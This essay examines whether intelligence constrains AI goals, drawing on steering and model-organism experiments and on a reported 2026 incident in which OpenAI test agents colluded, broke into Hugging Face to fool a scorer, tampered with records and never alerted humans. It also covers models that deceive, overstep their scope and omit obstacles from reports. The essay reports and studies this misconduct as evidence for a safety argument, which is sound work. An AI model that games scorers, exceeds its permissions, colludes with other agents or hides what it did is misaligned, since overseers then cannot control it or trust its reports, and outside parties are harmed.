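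### Rewarding a machine for almost anything

Dung argues that to undermine the thesis, critics would have to show that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He thinks reinforcement learning is some evidence that systems don't need them. For more or less any reward, he says, training can produce a system that is excellent at earning it. Even large models capable of very sophisticated processing can learn to maximise something as simple as a video game score.

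Game-playing systems with badly chosen rewards often find a way to collect points without playing the game as intended, such as moving in circles indefinitely. A system capable of superhuman play may therefore use its skill on something no human player would think worth doing.

For Dung, a system's goal is whatever its behaviour is organised around, so he takes the reward to determine the goal. The coin-collecting agent is a problem for this step. It earned its reward throughout training, then ran past the coin when researchers moved the coin. So a system can become skilled by training on a reward without having that reward as its goal.

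He also mentions that the reward must not be too sparse. Suppose an agent earns a point only when it finishes a paperclip, which takes 50 correct choices in a row, with four options for each. An agent that starts by choosing at random will succeed about once in 4⁵⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) attempts, so it will practically never earn a point to learn from. The workers whom the aliens pay for paperclips don't have this problem, because they learned to read and use tools while pursuing food, company and fun. An agent that had wanted only paperclips from the start might therefore be harder to train than one would expect from the task alone. Developers could reward the intermediate steps, but the agent might come to want those for their own sake, much as one of Langosco's agents kept collecting keys it didn't need.

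Dung leaves open whether many different rewards could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards could, broad ability would limit a system's possible goals. Language models are a doubtful test case because they learn much of what they know by predicting text, and some philosophers deny that a system trained only this way can have goals.

### An obsession with a bridge

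In May 2024, Anthropic made a language model obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge without further training. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had identified millions of features inside the model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them became active whenever the model read about the bridge or saw a picture of it. The researchers turned this feature up, and Anthropic let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours.

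Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model, when asked how to spend $10, recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. The model also wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post with the same title, Simon Willison (2024) reports that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

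The model could still write fluently and give some sort of answer, but its answers were less useful because it kept bringing up the bridge. Being fixated on a topic is different from having a goal, so this result doesn't show that a strange goal makes a system worse at other things. An agent that wanted to build as many bridges as possible would stop talking about them whenever that helped it get steel for them.

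Later experiments measured how this kind of intervention, known as steering, affects ability, often using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) found that models kept most of their score under weak steering and lost more as the steering got stronger. In *YaPO* (2026), steering models towards particular cultures hardly changed their scores.

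Adding good values can also reduce a model's ability. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, while the same method largely preserved its ability when steering it towards compassion. The score fell because the method also corrected neutral text, which interfered with answers that were already fine, and not because honesty is incompatible with knowledge. A loss of ability after other changes in values may likewise come from a clumsy method.

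### Exam results before and after

Fine-tuning can change a model's character more thoroughly than steering can. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models 11 characters, including a poet, a flatterer and a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-looking advice. They described each character in about ten first-person statements. A larger model produced example answers in character, and the researchers trained the small models to prefer those answers to their own. Each small model then wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations in character, and the researchers trained it on those.

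They gave three of the characters five standard tests of ability. These are the MMLU scores:

| Model | Original | Devoted to humanity's flourishing | Loving | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 64.1% | 65.3% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.1% | 74.2% | 74.4% | 73.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.6% | 59.5% | 59.2% | 56.8% |

The saboteur version of Llama lost 13.5 points. The other two saboteurs lost 0.6 and 3.8 points, which could be due to chance. On ARC Challenge, a test of school science, all three saboteurs did clearly worse, losing between 6 and 17 points.

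Maiya and colleagues suggest that the saboteur's lower scores may be by design, which would make them weaker support for Railton than they first appear. Its description includes an instruction to give plausible information that misleads people, and many of its training examples contained subtly wrong answers. If Llama had lost no knowledge but spoiled one in five of the answers it would have got right, its score would be 0.8 × 67.4 = 53.9 per cent, which matches the researchers' result. An ordinary exam can't distinguish a saboteur from a model that has lost knowledge. A fairer exam would give the saboteur a reason to answer correctly, for example by making correct answers the way to cause harm.

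In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of GPT-4.1, including some of the kind that show emergent misalignment, on 1,319 mathematics problems. They also trained new versions on examples with more reasoning written out. The original GPT-4.1 solved 94 per cent of the problems.

| Subject of the fine-tuning | Usual examples | Examples with more reasoning |
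|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 78% | 93% |
| Reward hacking | 74% | 85% |
| Harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography | 95% | 95% |

The third model often claims to be Hitler, yet it is as good at mathematics as the original. Adding reasoning to the insecure-code examples removed nearly all of the loss, so much of the loss probably came from their style. The comparison isn't perfect, because the added reasoning may also have changed how badly the model behaved.

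In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. It is the best-known model with a deliberately installed goal, but it provides little evidence here. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), a review of what 11 such projects measured, lists Marks's team as reporting how often the model showed the intended behaviour, but not its general knowledge or the quality of its conversation. Only four of the 11 projects reported general knowledge.

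### Can better training avoid the loss?

Researchers call deliberately flawed models "model organisms" because they study them as biologists study laboratory mice. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for instance about whether to buy a car, by having them imitate examples. The quality of the models' conversation was only 85.7 per cent of the original model's. When they instead trained new models on pairs of better and worse answers, the models learned the same rules and kept significantly more of their ability.

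They then trained models to give biased medical answers, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. Again, training on pairs preserved more medical knowledge than imitation did. They reduced the damage further by mixing the parameters of the biased model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_biased

Setting q = 1 gives the biased model, and q = 0 gives the original. One model had learned to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, and its accuracy on other medical questions had fallen to 82 per cent of the original's. Moving q towards 0 raised this to as much as 97 per cent. The bias was just as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but became too weak for the researchers' purposes at 0.6 and below. So the model could recover some of its lost accuracy without losing any of the bias.

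These results favour the strong form, since a loss that disappears when researchers change the method can't be an unavoidable result of the goal. But some goals are harder to install than others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes models each trained to serve one of three authorities: the grader that scores their work, the user, or the leadership of OpenAI. When asked whom it served, the model trained to serve the user named the grader in 5 per cent of answers and the leadership in 7 per cent. The grader's model named a wrong authority in at most 1 per cent of answers, and the leadership's model in at most 2 per cent.

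Earlier versions of the user's model sometimes reasoned about whose instructions take priority, for instance that system instructions rank above the user's, and then failed to side with the user. The new training examples contained no such reasoning, so the model had probably learned it before this training. A goal can therefore be hard to add to one model because it conflicts with what that model has already learned, but might be easy to add to another.

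### Do these models really have the new goals?

A model can pass a mathematics test and still be too inconsistent to pursue anything. To measure this, Graham and colleagues asked models 175 questions 20 times each. Another language model sorted the answers to each question into groups that contradicted one another, and the researchers calculated

H = −Σₖ pₖ × log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of positions the model takes. If half the answers say one thing and half say the opposite, it is 2. For leading commercial models the average was about 1.06, and for the model trained on insecure code it was about 2.4.

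The insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was. It once claimed to want maximum power when asked about goals its developers had not intended, and another time claimed to want to make the world a better place. The Hitler model was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. It seems to have learned to bring up Hitler in any context, which is closer to Golden Gate Claude's fixation on the bridge than to a dictator's ambitions.

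Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports a similar problem. Most of the altered models tested did well on MMLU, but nearly all had less coherent preferences than the originals, and many were worse at following instructions. A commenter replied that we should expect a model trained to be poetic to follow precise instructions less well. That is a fair explanation for the decline in instruction-following, but the commenter conceded that the loss of coherent preferences might point to something real.

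An agent with incoherent preferences would struggle to carry out a long plan, so incoherence could be the loss of ability that objectors need to show. But models with harmless new characters also lost coherence, so harmful goals can't be the only cause. Graham and colleagues restored normal coherence by mixing ordinary data into the training, in a small number of trials with models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics. They haven't shown that this works for models with harmful goals.

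### Training a strange goal from the start

In nearly all of these experiments, the model learned its abilities before it was given the new goal. Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues note in *The Model Organism Lottery* that researchers typically build model organisms by fine-tuning finished models. A model may keep its abilities when its goal is changed this late, but it doesn't follow that a model with only that goal from the start would have learned them.

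The new goals also seem shallow. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that further training on harmless examples could erase an installed behaviour and leave the model's ability intact. The tests mostly consist of short questions unrelated to the goal, so they don't show whether a model could pursue it through months of setbacks. Removing a model's safeguards is even weaker evidence, because it makes the model obey more requests without giving it a strange goal of its own.

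A better experiment would train agents from random starting values in a simulated world where they have to learn to explore, build and trade. One group would earn reward only for paperclips. A second would earn reward for many ordinary things, such as food and shelter, and could sell paperclips to buy them. Both groups would have the same size of network and the same amount of computation. The researchers could then calculate

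loss = 1 − (paperclips made by the first group / paperclips made by the second)

If the first group made 950 paperclips for every 1,000 made by the second, the gap would be 5 per cent. Repeating the experiment with larger networks would show whether the gap shrank towards zero, as Christiano's stricter test requires. A third group would earn reward only for one ordinary thing, such as food, and as rarely as the first group did for paperclips. If the third group did as badly as the first, the cause would be the sparse reward or the lack of variety, not the strangeness of the goal.

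The researchers would also have to check that the first group really wanted paperclips. They could set the agents tasks that took thousands of steps, in new worlds that contained objects resembling paperclips or where the easiest way to get paperclips had changed. The experiment would be harder with language models, because the text that gives them their abilities also teaches them human values. Training agents in a simulated world avoids that problem, but such a world may be too simple to produce the broad real-world ability that Dung was unsure about.

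## Would the objections hold before AI becomes dangerous? The agent incidents of 2026

Greater intelligence might make machines good only after they have become dangerous. Suppose we could measure an AI's ability on a single scale. Let D be the level at which it can do great harm, and M the level at which moral insight or reflection would reliably guide it. If M is no higher than D, moral insight or reflection will already guide any system that can do great harm. If M is higher, there will be a period in which AI is dangerous and its conduct is still unreliable.

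An objection to the orthogonality thesis protects us from the first dangerous systems only if it gives us a reason to think that M comes at or before D. A later M could still shorten the dangerous period. Suppose that M is six doublings of ability above D, that ability doubles every four months, and that each month in between carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The gap lasts 24 months, so the chance of a catastrophe before AI reaches M is

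1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 38%

If M were only three doublings above D, the chance would fall to about 22 per cent.

Neither D nor M is a single point. D depends on a system's tools and permissions, how many copies run at once, and how closely people watch them. M depends on how developers train the system. Developers can therefore influence both.

### Which objections might take effect in time?

Optimists often describe what a superintelligence would do without considering the less intelligent machines that would come before it. In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, the AI researcher Craig Kaplan said that intelligent entities become more thoughtful as they get smarter, and that a superintelligence would realise that killing everybody is not a good purpose. Shapira replied that a "slaughter bot" could be much smarter than humans. Even if Kaplan is right about superintelligence, a less intelligent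 machine might be able to kill a great many people before it was smart enough to realise that this is not a good purpose.

Several of the objections leave open how intelligent an AI must be before they apply. The argument from moral realism concerns what a superintelligence would discover, and Chalmers's "morality explosion" would unfold over generations of machines that design their successors. The claim that competition would eliminate crude goals depends on powerful rivals having time to compete, so the danger would come first. An ontological shift could upset an AI's goal at any stage, but an AI can attack computers or help make weapons using concepts that humans already have.

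Müller and Cannon's objection does better. On their account, any machine that could escape human control can also reflect on its goals, so this ability should arrive by the time AI reaches D. But M also requires that reflection reliably change the machine's conduct.

The argument that language models absorb human values from text is the most promising, because it concerns systems that already exist. If it is right, M might come well before D. However, after training a model on text, developers use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks. Unless they also check the model's methods, this training rewards good results even when no decent person would have used those methods. If a task is impossible, only attempts that cheat can be rewarded, and rewarding them makes that kind of cheating more likely. As developers do more reinforcement learning, the values in human writing may have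 less influence, and a model that once seemed to pass M could fall back below it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were language models that could use software tools and work on a task for days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's technical report on the incident.

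The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each one, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to obtain an answer called a flag. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other. It had also left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to find out what the models could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks.

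In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and that the trouble usually began with those whose tasks were impossible. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal server. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

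About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with this kind of test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also obtained passwords and other credentials for parts of the company's infrastructure. The break-in was serious but fell far short of the great harm that defines D.

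### What moved the agents?

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to cheat on the test by producing the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive:

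| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
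| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. Earlier accounts, such as Fortune (2026), had described the agents as looking for answers to the test.

The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version checked only the flag. They could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

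Reward hacking seems to explain only part of this behavior, because the agents also did things that had little to do with their own scores. Many shared discoveries that only others could use. Some took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, sometimes under pressure from other agents. OpenAI quotes one agent as observing that it had been given a cybersecurity task and had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents in certain settings, and it thinks this habit spread to settings where they were supposed to work alone. The agents' goals therefore shifted during the incident, but they did not become more moral.

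### Human values without reliable restraint

The incident counts against the hope that training on human text will keep AI agents well behaved. The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some called it unethical. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part.

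Another agent stopped because it had no permission to run its code on Hugging Face's systems. A fellow agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

Moral ideas did have some effect. A few agents refused to join. When one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first dropped the idea. A third agent continued the attack but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks. M, however, requires more than occasional restraint.

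No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered it. If each of the 1,200 agents had had a 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm, independently of the others, the chance that none would do so is

0.99¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. Copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so their choices were not independent. Some also saw no way to contact a human, although they did not look for one. Still, in a group this large, even a weak tendency to report wrongdoing would probably have exposed the attack, so the agents' tendency must have been very weak or absent.

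These agents could think about whether their conduct was right and then continue with it, much like Dung's machine, which can reason about morality without caring about it. Müller and Cannon could reply that the agents lacked general intelligence. But then a group of machines without general intelligence escaped its developer's controls and broke into another company, and did so more easily than Müller and Cannon's argument suggests.

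The agents' training may explain some of this. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. We would expect this if reinforcement learning weakens the influence of human values. But OpenAI says only that the reinforced cheating may have contributed to the attack, and Wijk and colleagues did not study the models' training. Human text could also be part of the cause, since people often excuse bad conduct by saying that everyone else does it.

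### A familiar task and a late correction

A more hopeful reading is that the agents, unlike a paperclip maximiser, had an understandable goal. They were trying to pass a test and did not set out to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents tampered with some records of their work, but their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found little reasoning about how to deceive humans, though they could not rule out having missed some.

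A familiar goal is easier for developers to anticipate and correct. OpenAI now trains agents to recognise broken tasks, ask for clarification and stop safely. If this works, an agent will no longer have to choose between cheating and earning nothing. The company also reports that running its models with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

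This is a large improvement, but it doesn't mean that the models had reached M. If an agent behaves well only when it has the right instructions and software around it, much of its good behavior is due to them. They make the system less dangerous, which in effect raises D, but they don't show that it has better values.

Developers also caught the problem later than the hopeful reading suggests. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent use a message board and gain forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' written reasoning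 would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the company had not switched it on for these tests.

Detection was reportedly faster in September. According to IBTimes UK, a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November alleges that an agent in a training run escaped its controls on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had disclosed only 27 of these incidents. These claims have not been tested in court, and the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks.

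The July incident supports only limited conclusions. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. That model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They also did not investigate whether the agents would have been willing to do worse.

Experts draw very different conclusions from the incident. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, still thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is close to zero. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that similar failures could easily occur in financial markets. One of the three investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning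 shot and perhaps the last one we will get. We can't determine who is right from this incident alone, because one break-in isn't enough to estimate how often such failures would lead to something much worse.

It does, however, suggest that a group of agents may reach D before any single agent does. Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone. AI can become dangerous if developers run more copies of the models they have, as well as if they build better ones.

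### A more capable model that stayed on the shelf

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Rai's article and other press accounts rely on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*.

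According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before it had finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. Similarly, an employee who never gives up may break through a locked door to get the files he needs.

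This pair of models shows that a model can become more capable without becoming more restrained, so D could approach while M gets no nearer. One pair can't establish that more capable AI behaves worse. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions and reward it for better behaviour. The company evidently expects different training to produce different conduct from the same underlying abilities, as the practical form of the thesis would suggest.

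Optimists can fairly point out that OpenAI's tests found the problem before the public got the model. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising tests.

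A model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI reports the opposite for models that often reasoned about how a test would score them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests still provide some information. However, OpenAI warns that more capable models are better at spotting artificial situations.

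One minor failure is harder to explain as an agent trying too hard to finish its task. In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text.

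ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The assessment could provide independent evidence on whether human values lose influence as such training grows, which the July investigation did not examine.

### When people choose a harmful goal

Even if AI systems would converge on good values when left alone, people could still train them to be harmful. Researchers have already made capable language models broadly harmful with a few thousand training examples, and someone with bad intentions could do the same.

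OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon, and it warns that people may use such abilities deliberately in attacks. Suppose that 1,000 groups can retrain a sufficiently capable model, and that each has a 1 in 200 chance of wanting to use it for great harm. If these chances are independent, the probability that no group wants to do so is

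0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

People who want to cause harm may fail, and others could use AI systems for defence. But the calculation shows that the usual behaviour of AI systems is a poor guide to the risk from misuse, because a few exceptions may be enough to cause harm.

Under a stronger kind of convergence, every sufficiently intelligent system would reject harmful goals, however people had trained it, so nobody could misuse a system above M. But if D comes before M, it will be possible to build systems that are capable enough to do great harm without being intelligent enough to refuse. An attacker would have good reason to prefer these systems even after better ones existed.

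An attacker might not need to give the machine a harmful final goal, because an obedient model with no wish to hurt anyone could still carry out a harmful order. To prevent this, M has to include a reliable willingness to refuse that survives attempts to train it away.

### What would settle the timing?

An optimist who relies on these objections needs evidence, beyond good answers to moral questions, that M comes at or before D in the systems people build. As agents become more capable, they would have to become more reliable at stopping or reporting a problem when a task is impossible, even when they have no extra safeguards, when other agents urge them to continue, and when they do not think they are being tested. This would have to remain true as developers use more reinforcement learning. To cover misuse, the optimist would also have to show that retraining cannot easily remove the restraint,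 or that few dangerous people will be able to retrain such systems.

An optimist could instead argue that developers will keep AI under control until M arrives. Better monitoring, isolation and testing might well make this possible. But safety would then come from human precautions, and the optimist would have to show that these can keep up with larger and more capable groups of agents.

A pessimist needs evidence that D comes before M, but doesn't have to show that M will never come. The July attack shows that agents can overstep their limits before their values reliably restrain them, but not that such agents can do great harm. The pessimist would have to show that agents keep behaving this way as they become able to do great harm, despite the training and safeguards that developers add in response. The agents wouldn't have to want something as strange as paperclips, because one that pursues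 an ordinary task too far could be dangerous enough.

Researchers could measure some of this directly by giving successive models the same tools, impossible tasks and opportunities to cheat, inside well-isolated systems. If the share of agents that attack outside infrastructure fell towards zero as ability increased, M would look closer. If about the same share of agents did so while their attacks became more powerful, the pessimist would have the better case.
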